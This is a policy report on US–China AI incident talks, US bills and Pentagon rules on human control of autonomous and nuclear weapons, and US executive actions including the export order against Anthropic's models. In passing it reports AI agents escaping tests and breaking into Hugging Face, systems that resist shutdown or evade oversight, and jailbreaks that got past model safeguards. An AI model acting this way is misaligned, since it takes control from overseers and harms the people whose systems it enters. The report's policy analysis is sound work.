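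Days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese statement described an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November" and a channel for "AI incidents".

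CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government did not use the term in its own statement. The difference is probably small in practice, because President Trump uses the term for AI in general. But it would matter if an American official later took "SI incidents" to mean only those involving AI more capable than people, which would exclude ordinary failures.

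The leaders also differed over what to do about the risks. According to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The announcement left most of the channel undefined. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the channel had no start date and no agreed list of incidents or of information to share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

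Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit Triolo's description but might not cause the kind of harm Chan had in mind.

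Neither country's reporting rules fit the channel well. The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, and California gives developers 15 days in most cases, which is far too slow for a hotline. In China, network operators have generally had to report significant cybersecurity incidents within four hours since November 2025, and critical infrastructure operators within one. But those rules cover damage to networks and data, so an operator might report an intrusion without knowing that an AI agent was responsible.

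Triolo also warned that the channel would last only if the two sides could protect sensitive information. An alert about a runaway model could reveal to a rival what the model can do and where its safeguards are weak. Each government would be tempted to delay a warning until it was sure the incident had crossed the border, when the warning would be less useful.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That agenda is more ambitious than a hotline and closer to what S. 2938 would do within the United States. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place.

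Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. China said the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but conceded that "we have to watch it".

Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on one limit, that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The understanding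 is therefore weaker than the one Xi and President Biden reached in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing.

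## Human authority over nuclear weapons and lethal force

US law sets few requirements for human control of AI in weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon directive, which the Defense Department can rewrite or waive on its own authority. Since 2023, members of Congress have tried to write firmer limits into law, first for nuclear weapons and, in 2026, for lethal force in general.

### From a spending ban to a statement of policy

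Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, the only Republican of the four, proposed a bill in April 2023 to restrict the use of autonomous systems in nuclear launches. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), would have barred the government from spending money on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for one, unless the system was subject to "meaningful human control". That meant people had to control which targets the system selected and engaged, and when, where and how it was used. The bill had no penalty of its own, but officials who spent the money anyway could have faced discipline under the Antideficiency Act, a general law against unauthorised federal spending.

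The bill would have turned part of existing policy into law, so that a later president could not undo it alone. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration had already promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The word "informing" made the 2022 policy broader than the bill. An AI program used to interpret radar and satellite data and warn the president of an attack would not be a weapon or select a target, so the bill's spending ban would not apply. The president would still make the decision, but perhaps within minutes and largely on the basis of the program's output.

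The bill lapsed at the end of the 118th Congress. In December 2024 Congress passed a weaker provision in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2025, the annual defence policy law. It states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The provision is a statement of policy and contains no ban or penalty. It also concerns what happens after a president has decided, so it adds little protection against bad advice from AI.

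On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not accept inspections or agree on what "human control" meant, and the statement is not a treaty. It was still useful because each leader had publicly accepted a standard that the other could hold him to.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee revived the idea of a ban in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike the 2023 bill, it does not cover the use of AI to select nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning that use too, in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable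 Military AI Act of 2026* (2026).

| Text | What it commits anyone to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch bill, April 2023 | No federal money for autonomous launch or nuclear targeting without meaningful human control | None; it lapsed |
| Fiscal 2025 defence act, December 2024 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including positive human action to carry out a president's decision | Law, but only a statement of policy |
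| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Both leaders affirm the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political |
| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 draft, June 2026 | The Defense Department may not use AI for the decision to launch or detonate | Binding if it survives in the final act |

### The Pentagon's standard for other weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons generally. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

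The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who writes that human judgment here means broader involvement in how, when, where and why the military uses a weapon. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. That person may have approved a type of target in an area without seeing the particular vehicle or building that the weapon hits.

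Most of the human judgment therefore comes before the weapon is in use, and the directive requires two reviews meant to secure it. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the system. Before the military fields it, the system needs approval again from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews if there is an "urgent military need".

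So far, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report what it does under the directive. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and its expected duration. But as Basumallik and colleagues point out, the department doesn't have to tell Congress if it extends a waiver beyond the expected duration.

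The definition of an autonomous weapon is also in dispute, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on it. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, covers any weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without intervention by, or communication with, an operator. Because of the "or", a weapon that could find targets by itself but needed a person to fire would count under the bill but not under the directive.

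### A drone that loses its radio link

Degrees of human involvement are easiest to tell apart when communications fail. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy mobile missile launchers inside a ten-kilometre square during the next hour. After 20 minutes, the enemy jams the drone's radio link. Five minutes later, the drone's software classifies a vehicle as a launcher.

If the rule requires a person in the loop, an operator has to approve the strike. Jamming prevents the operator from seeing the vehicle or sending an order, so the drone holds its fire. The weapon is now useless, and whoever is in the vehicle survives.

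With a person on the loop, the operator watches and can call off a strike. Without a communications link, a drone programmed to attack unless the operator objects will fire and nobody can stop it, but one programmed to attack only while someone is watching will hold its fire, as it would with a person in the loop.

Under a rule that a person must be responsible for the weapon, the commander makes the human decision by choosing the type of target, the area and the hour. The drone then fires without further approval, and the commander answers for the result. If the vehicle turns out to be a civilian fuel truck, investigators will know whom to question, but the rule will not have protected the driver. Requiring a person to approve each strike might have saved the driver, if the operator had looked carefully and could see clearly enough to tell a truck from a launcher.

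Directive 3000.09 is closest to the last of these rules. The drone could lawfully fire without a link if it had passed its reviews and the commander had used appropriate judgment in sending it.

### Senator Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility"

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy combat pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate as S. 4682 on 4 June 2026. Under its definition of ultimate human responsibility, a commander or operator must be able to understand the setting in which the weapon operates, to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force", and to ensure that the weapon complies with the law.

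The bill weakens several of its own requirements. For example, weapons must have fail-safes that allow manual control when an enemy jams them, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that a drone designed to work without a link has no suitable means of manual control, and the requirement would then not apply to the weapons that raise the problem.

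Its testing rules are firmer. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office tests weapons but doesn't buy them, would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the military could field it. In each review, a team of testers would attack the system under realistic conditions, including jamming, false signals and lost communications. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses, including cases where a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent but did not fire. Operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal.

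### The Coons–Reed bill

Senators Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on defence spending, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced a broader bill four days later. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would make it official policy to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, with continuous and rigorous human oversight.

The bill keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and divides weapons into two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails to act as designed, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. These categories do little to clarify the phrase, because they don't specify what a person has to do and the bill attaches no different duties to Level 2 weapons.

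The bill would require the under secretary for research and engineering to verify each weapon before development and again before fielding, the second time in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Each verification would be valid for three years. The directive requires three officials to agree, so this part of the bill would leave the decision to fewer people.

A weapon could meet one of the main design rules in either of two ways. Its designers could build it to complete its attacks within a period, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. Otherwise, it would have to end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The drone limited to a ten-kilometre square and one hour meets the rule in the first way and could fire without any link to an operator. A drone without such limits would need further input, so it would have to stop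 if its radio were jammed.

Other clauses of the bill are harder to reconcile with a drone that is out of contact. Personnel must "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons and keep a means of deactivating any that behave in unintended or illegal ways, and they can do neither while the enemy is jamming the link. The bill's tenth exception covers weapons without continuous human monitoring if the Secretary of Defense finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days.

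This exception resembles an idea that Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reports from a memo on the bill: requiring human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". It treats human control as a safeguard the military could drop once machines perform better. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid mistakes, but unacceptable to anyone who thinks a machine should never choose to kill, however accurate it is.

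The bill's exceptions do not apply to its outright prohibitions. The Secretary could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, to track or target people in the United States without a warrant in most cases, or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, unless another statute allowed it.

### The committee's text and the House's alternatives

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote much of the Coons–Reed bill and substantial parts of Kelly's into its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. The Republican majority accepted the rules as part of the base text, which is a better sign of the rules' prospects than the number of Democrats who introduced similar bills. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of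 its cost and President Trump's war with Iran.

The committee's text would require weapons to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and to keep records of how they selected their targets. It would also put the directive's review process into law and create Kelly's record of incidents. The testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. With fewer resources and more weapons to test, the office would have to work more slowly or test less thoroughly.

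The House's draft is looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. In the drone's case, this would mainly ensure that investigators could identify the person responsible afterwards.

On 17 July, Representatives Beyer, Tom Barrett (a Republican) and Sara Jacobs (a Democrat) proposed a stricter rule, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), intentionally lethal uses of AI weapons would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Beyer said no machine should have the power to decide to kill someone "on its own", but the bill's "or" means that oversight alone might be enough. The bill more clearly requires commanders, for five years, to check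 any target an AI system proposes against a source that doesn't use AI.

In June, Representative Valerie Foushee filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee that dealt more directly with loss of control. It singled out, among others, systems that had demonstrated an ability to "resist shutdown", evade oversight or prevent people from reliably switching them off. The other proposals mainly assume that a weapon will obey its operator if the link between them works. That is probably true of most current weapons, but the assumption may be less safe once the military puts frontier models in charge of them.

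| Text | Human role | Who checks the weapon | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding | Waiver for urgent military need |
| Kelly's S. 4682 | Ability to understand, supervise, intervene and ensure legality | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Several duties apply only "when appropriate given system design" |
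| Coons–Reed bill | Appropriate levels of human judgment, with monitoring and a means of deactivation | Under secretary for research and engineering | Ten categories, including some defensive weapons and mines |
| Beyer–Barrett–Jacobs bill | Oversight, approval or a human in the loop for intentionally lethal use | Commanders verify AI-generated targets | Missile defence |

### The argument about speed

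The military objects to these rules partly because of the speed of combat. A missile that travels a kilometre per second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. If 20 arrive together, an operator who had to approve each interception would have a second and a half for each.

The sponsors largely accept this point. The Coons–Reed bill exempts weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Kelly's bill also allows interceptors under human supervision. In a massed attack, the supervisor can sometimes do little more than switch the whole defence off, but an interceptor's mistaken shot at a missile usually does less harm than a drone's mistaken strike on a truck.

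Jamming is a stronger objection to requiring human approval for every strike, because a drone that must wait for permission cannot strike when the enemy blocks its radio. Drones may account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Neither Senate bill requires approval for every strike, and both rely more on limits and tests that come before the mission.

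The other kind of speed is how quickly the military can adopt new weapons. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He went further in a January memo, which said the military must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill, says, by contrast, that "speed must be matched with care". Hegseth and the summary agree that China and Russia are bringing AI into their forces at an accelerating pace, so the dispute is over how much checking the United States can do without falling behind.

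The checks could be a considerable burden. Kelly's bill would require retesting after any significant software update, and engineers might need to change a drone's software every few weeks to defeat new jamming. The Coons–Reed bill is more flexible because it would treat a variant that is substantially similar to a verified weapon as verified. The under secretary could also waive an updated legal review during a real conflict. These provisions would save time, but a small software change can make a "substantially similar" weapon behave very differently.

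A 2026 strike on an Iranian school, which killed 175 people, most of them young girls, shows the danger of hurried targeting. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite, argued that out-of-date information had led Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, to select the school, which had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. He said that people had failed to update a database, and that others had built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal". Human approval of the strike would have helped only if the person giving it had better information. The House bill's rule on checking targets against a source without AI addresses this problem most directly, provided that the second source doesn't rely on the same outdated database.

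### What has survived

None of the 2026 proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. The House and Senate had separate bills, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784, and negotiators had not yet released a joint text, though Eastland reported in Business Standard that they expected to do so within days. Until then, it was not known whether they had kept the ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions or the other rules on AI weapons.

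The result matters more than usual because the directive is due to change. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would effectively override the president's order by preventing the removal of people from decisions to use force. It would at least set a minimum for any new directive, though phrases such as "appropriate levels" would leave the Pentagon wide discretion over what that minimum was. The committee's text also does not specify whether the existing waivers could continue.

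Even if negotiators dropped every new rule, the reporting duties from earlier years would remain, and so would a committee on more capable AI that Congress created in the fiscal 2026 act. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the panel of senior officials, whose subjects include artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work). The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair it under Section 1535 of the act.

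The AI Futures Steering Committee must forecast how advanced AI will develop, assess what rivals are doing and how the technology would affect the military, and write a policy for evaluating and governing such systems. It must also propose a strategy with ethical, policy and technical guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making", in the words of Basumallik and colleagues. Those guardrails could include ways for people to override a system. Overriding an AI that understands its operators' plans is harder than overriding a drone that has lost radio contact.

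The act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set it up, and by the end of June no public document showed whether it had done so. Even if the Pentagon met that deadline, the committee could meet as few as three or four times before its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. It will then have 11 months to put its recommendations into practice before it closes at the end of 2027.

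## US presidents' orders and security powers, 2023 to 2026

Congress has put some duties on the Pentagon but none on frontier developers in general, so US presidents have had to rely on executive orders, voluntary agreements and statutes passed for other purposes. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on their models. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and his own order ruled out licensing. Ten days later, his administration's use of export law took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide.

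### Biden's order and the Defense Production Act

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strongest section relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Biden used only the power to demand information.

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples included models that make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction and models that permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Until the Commerce Department set a technical definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report such models even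 at the planning stage.

The order required the companies to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected from theft, and the results of red-teaming. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. While the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. But a company that had run no such tests had no results to report, and the order did not let officials stop a release, even if the results were alarming.

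Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who wilfully withheld the information risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics, many of them Republicans, said Congress had never meant a law about defence production to support continuing oversight of commercial software. The administration answered that the government needed to know what the most capable models could do to plan for national defence. That is a fair reason to ask for information, though it would have been a poor one for blocking a product.

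Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finished it. Since no known model passed 10^26 operations until a month after the revocation, the reports made under the order probably dealt mostly with plans and security. Because they were confidential, outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

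### The memorandum of October 2024

Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 gave instructions to federal agencies and placed no duties on companies. It divided the testing of dangerous capabilities according to expertise:

| Agency | What it was to test |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (Commerce Department) | Help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons; malicious behaviour that a model carries out autonomously; automated development of other models with these abilities |
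| National Security Agency (NSA) | Offensive cyber threats, in classified tests |
| Department of Energy | Nuclear and radiological risks |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute together | Chemical and biological threats, for which they first had to plan classified tests |

The memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, with the developers' consent. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would instead give the whole programme to the Department of Energy. The memorandum's division of work between agencies seems more sensible for weapons, because nuclear scientists have no special advantage in judging whether a model can break into a bank's computers. However, it left responsibility for loss-of-control risks with a small civilian institute that depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

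A framework issued with the memorandum barred national security agencies from certain uses of AI. They could not use it:

- to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- to infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
- to make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
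- to issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without a sufficient warning to readers;
- to take the human out of the loop in nuclear decisions, a ban that repeated the promise in the 2022 nuclear review.

Words such as "solely" and "final" limit these bans considerably. An immigration officer who approves every AI recommendation without reading the file still formally makes the final decision.

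### The Gladstone report

The most drastic proposals of this period came from Gladstone AI, a small consultancy that the State Department paid $250,000 in 2022 to study the security risks of advanced AI. In its report, *Defense in Depth* (2024), Gladstone identified two main dangers, weaponisation and loss of control, and said that in the worst case they could threaten human survival.

Gladstone AI, a consultancy, proposed a new federal agency that would set a limit on the computation used to train a model, above which training would be illegal. Developers would need the agency's permission to train and release models above a lower limit. Gladstone suggested that the agency could set the upper limit just above the computation used for the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Under such a limit, xAI could not have legally trained Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used over 20 times as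 much computation as GPT-4. Gladstone also urged Congress to consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models, and called for tighter controls on AI chips and more money for safety research.

The evidence was weaker than the proposals required. Gladstone's staff had spoken to more than 200 people, but many of the most striking claims came from anonymous employees of AI laboratories, and readers could not check them. Some of these employees privately estimated a 4% to 20% chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Gladstone called the estimates informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred, although even the highest estimate left an 80% chance that none would. The larger problem is that estimates from a small, non-random group of unnamed people can't establish a probability.

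The State Department said the report did not represent the government's views. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limit on training. The government did not adopt it, but both dangers that Gladstone named later appeared in S. 2938.

### Testing by agreement

Both administrations preferred to ask developers for access to their models. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test models internally and externally before release. In July 2024, the AI Safety Institute issued draft guidelines on how developers can prevent the misuse of their models, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The next month, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access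 to major new models before and after release.

When the institute tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, publicly available jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. Neither the agreement nor any law required Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it stayed on sale.

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept it as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. CAISI focuses on capabilities with a clear link to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and also assesses foreign models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes partnerships with CAISI as existing building blocks of a national safety system. These partnerships give government testers access they would otherwise lack, but the company decides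 whether to continue.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners would use their early access to strengthen their defences. Unlike S. 2938, the order requires protection for the company's intellectual property and against leaks by insiders.

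Unlike a compute threshold, the test measures capability directly. But it measures only cyber skills, so a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot tell what threshold the NSA has set or whether it applies the same one to every company.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order gives the government no power to delay a model's release if the developer declines to take part or the testers find something alarming.

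Trump had called off the signing of an earlier draft in May, hours before the ceremony. That draft had a 90-day access period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's testing as mandatory, while The Washington Times (2026) says it was voluntary, as in the signed order. The reports may differ because some officials had pushed to make the framework mandatory, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the shorter access period and kept the framework voluntary. Ryan Baasch, a deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause against licensing.

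The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This would be hard to apply if a company's AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a computer, because the main federal hacking offences require intent and the company would not have intended the break-in.

Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August, three days after the framework was due. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the resulting rules private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. Secrecy makes sense for a test that an enemy could study, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who takes part and what they have to do.

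### The export order against Anthropic

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order that ruled out licensing, the government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale. Mythos 5, the model Fable 5 is built on, is stronger at cybersecurity and had a more limited release.

The government used export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They can apply inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner there can count as an export to that person's country. Violations can bring large civil fines and, if wilful, up to 20 years in prison.

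Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic believed the concern was a single jailbreak, which it said essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

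The company said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It expected someone eventually would. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, no frontier developer could release any model.

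That argument is strong if Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, and the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet support the point that such weaknesses are common. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem minor. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence, so officials might have known of something worse. Without a published technical case from the government, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was an overreaction or a sensible precaution.

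The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two stages. About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune reported, citing a letter seen by Bloomberg. On 30 June he told the company that it no longer needed an export licence for either model, according to GigaLaw's *Commerce Department Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Models*. The controls had lasted 18 days, and customers began to regain access on 1 July.

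The two sides explained the end of the export controls differently. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the usual export-law term for goods reaching the wrong hands. He also said the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Neither phrase is specific enough for another developer to know what it must do to avoid the same restrictions.

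### Using powers written for something else

The order showed that the US government can already take a leading commercial model offline within hours if the company cooperates. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 did not prevent this, because it limits only what that section authorises and does not mention export law. The department's licence requirement therefore worked much like the licensing that Trump had just refused.

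Export law was a poor fit for the problem because the order restricted only foreigners, and a jailbreak is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not immediately separate its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer that checks nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order, which might then be less effective.

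The legal basis is also uncertain. Export controls normally apply when software or technical information passes to a foreigner. Fable 5's users receive answers, but the model weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The government could argue that the answers contain controlled technology, though that reading is less natural for a chatbot's ordinary output. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the question unsettled.

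Export law would not help much with loss of control either. It could not easily have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face a month later, because that attack began in a company's own test and did not depend on a foreign customer. It also generally does not cover software already published for anyone to download, so it offers little protection against a dangerous open-weight model.

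Companies have few ways to contest such an order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review. That exemption suits shipments of missile parts, but it is harsh for a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. S. 5616, the Romney group's 2024 bill, would also have allowed officials to block a release, but it specified the risk they had to assess, set a deadline and provided for an appeal.

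Supporters of a strong executive can reply that a president who sees a serious threat must use the law that exists, and that 18 days of disruption is acceptable if the threat was real. Biden relied on similar reasoning when he used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies. But an unnecessary shutdown does more harm than an unnecessary report, because it cuts off every customer, while a report takes up some staff time.

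Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The sponsors of the House kill-switch bill cite the June order to argue for a dedicated power.

### The White House Accord

After repeated escapes by AI agents over the summer, the administration returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had, however, joined Biden's 2023 pledge.

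The industry largely wrote the terms itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta discussed regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before and then circulated a draft to other executives, according to Semafor, as reported in NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win support.

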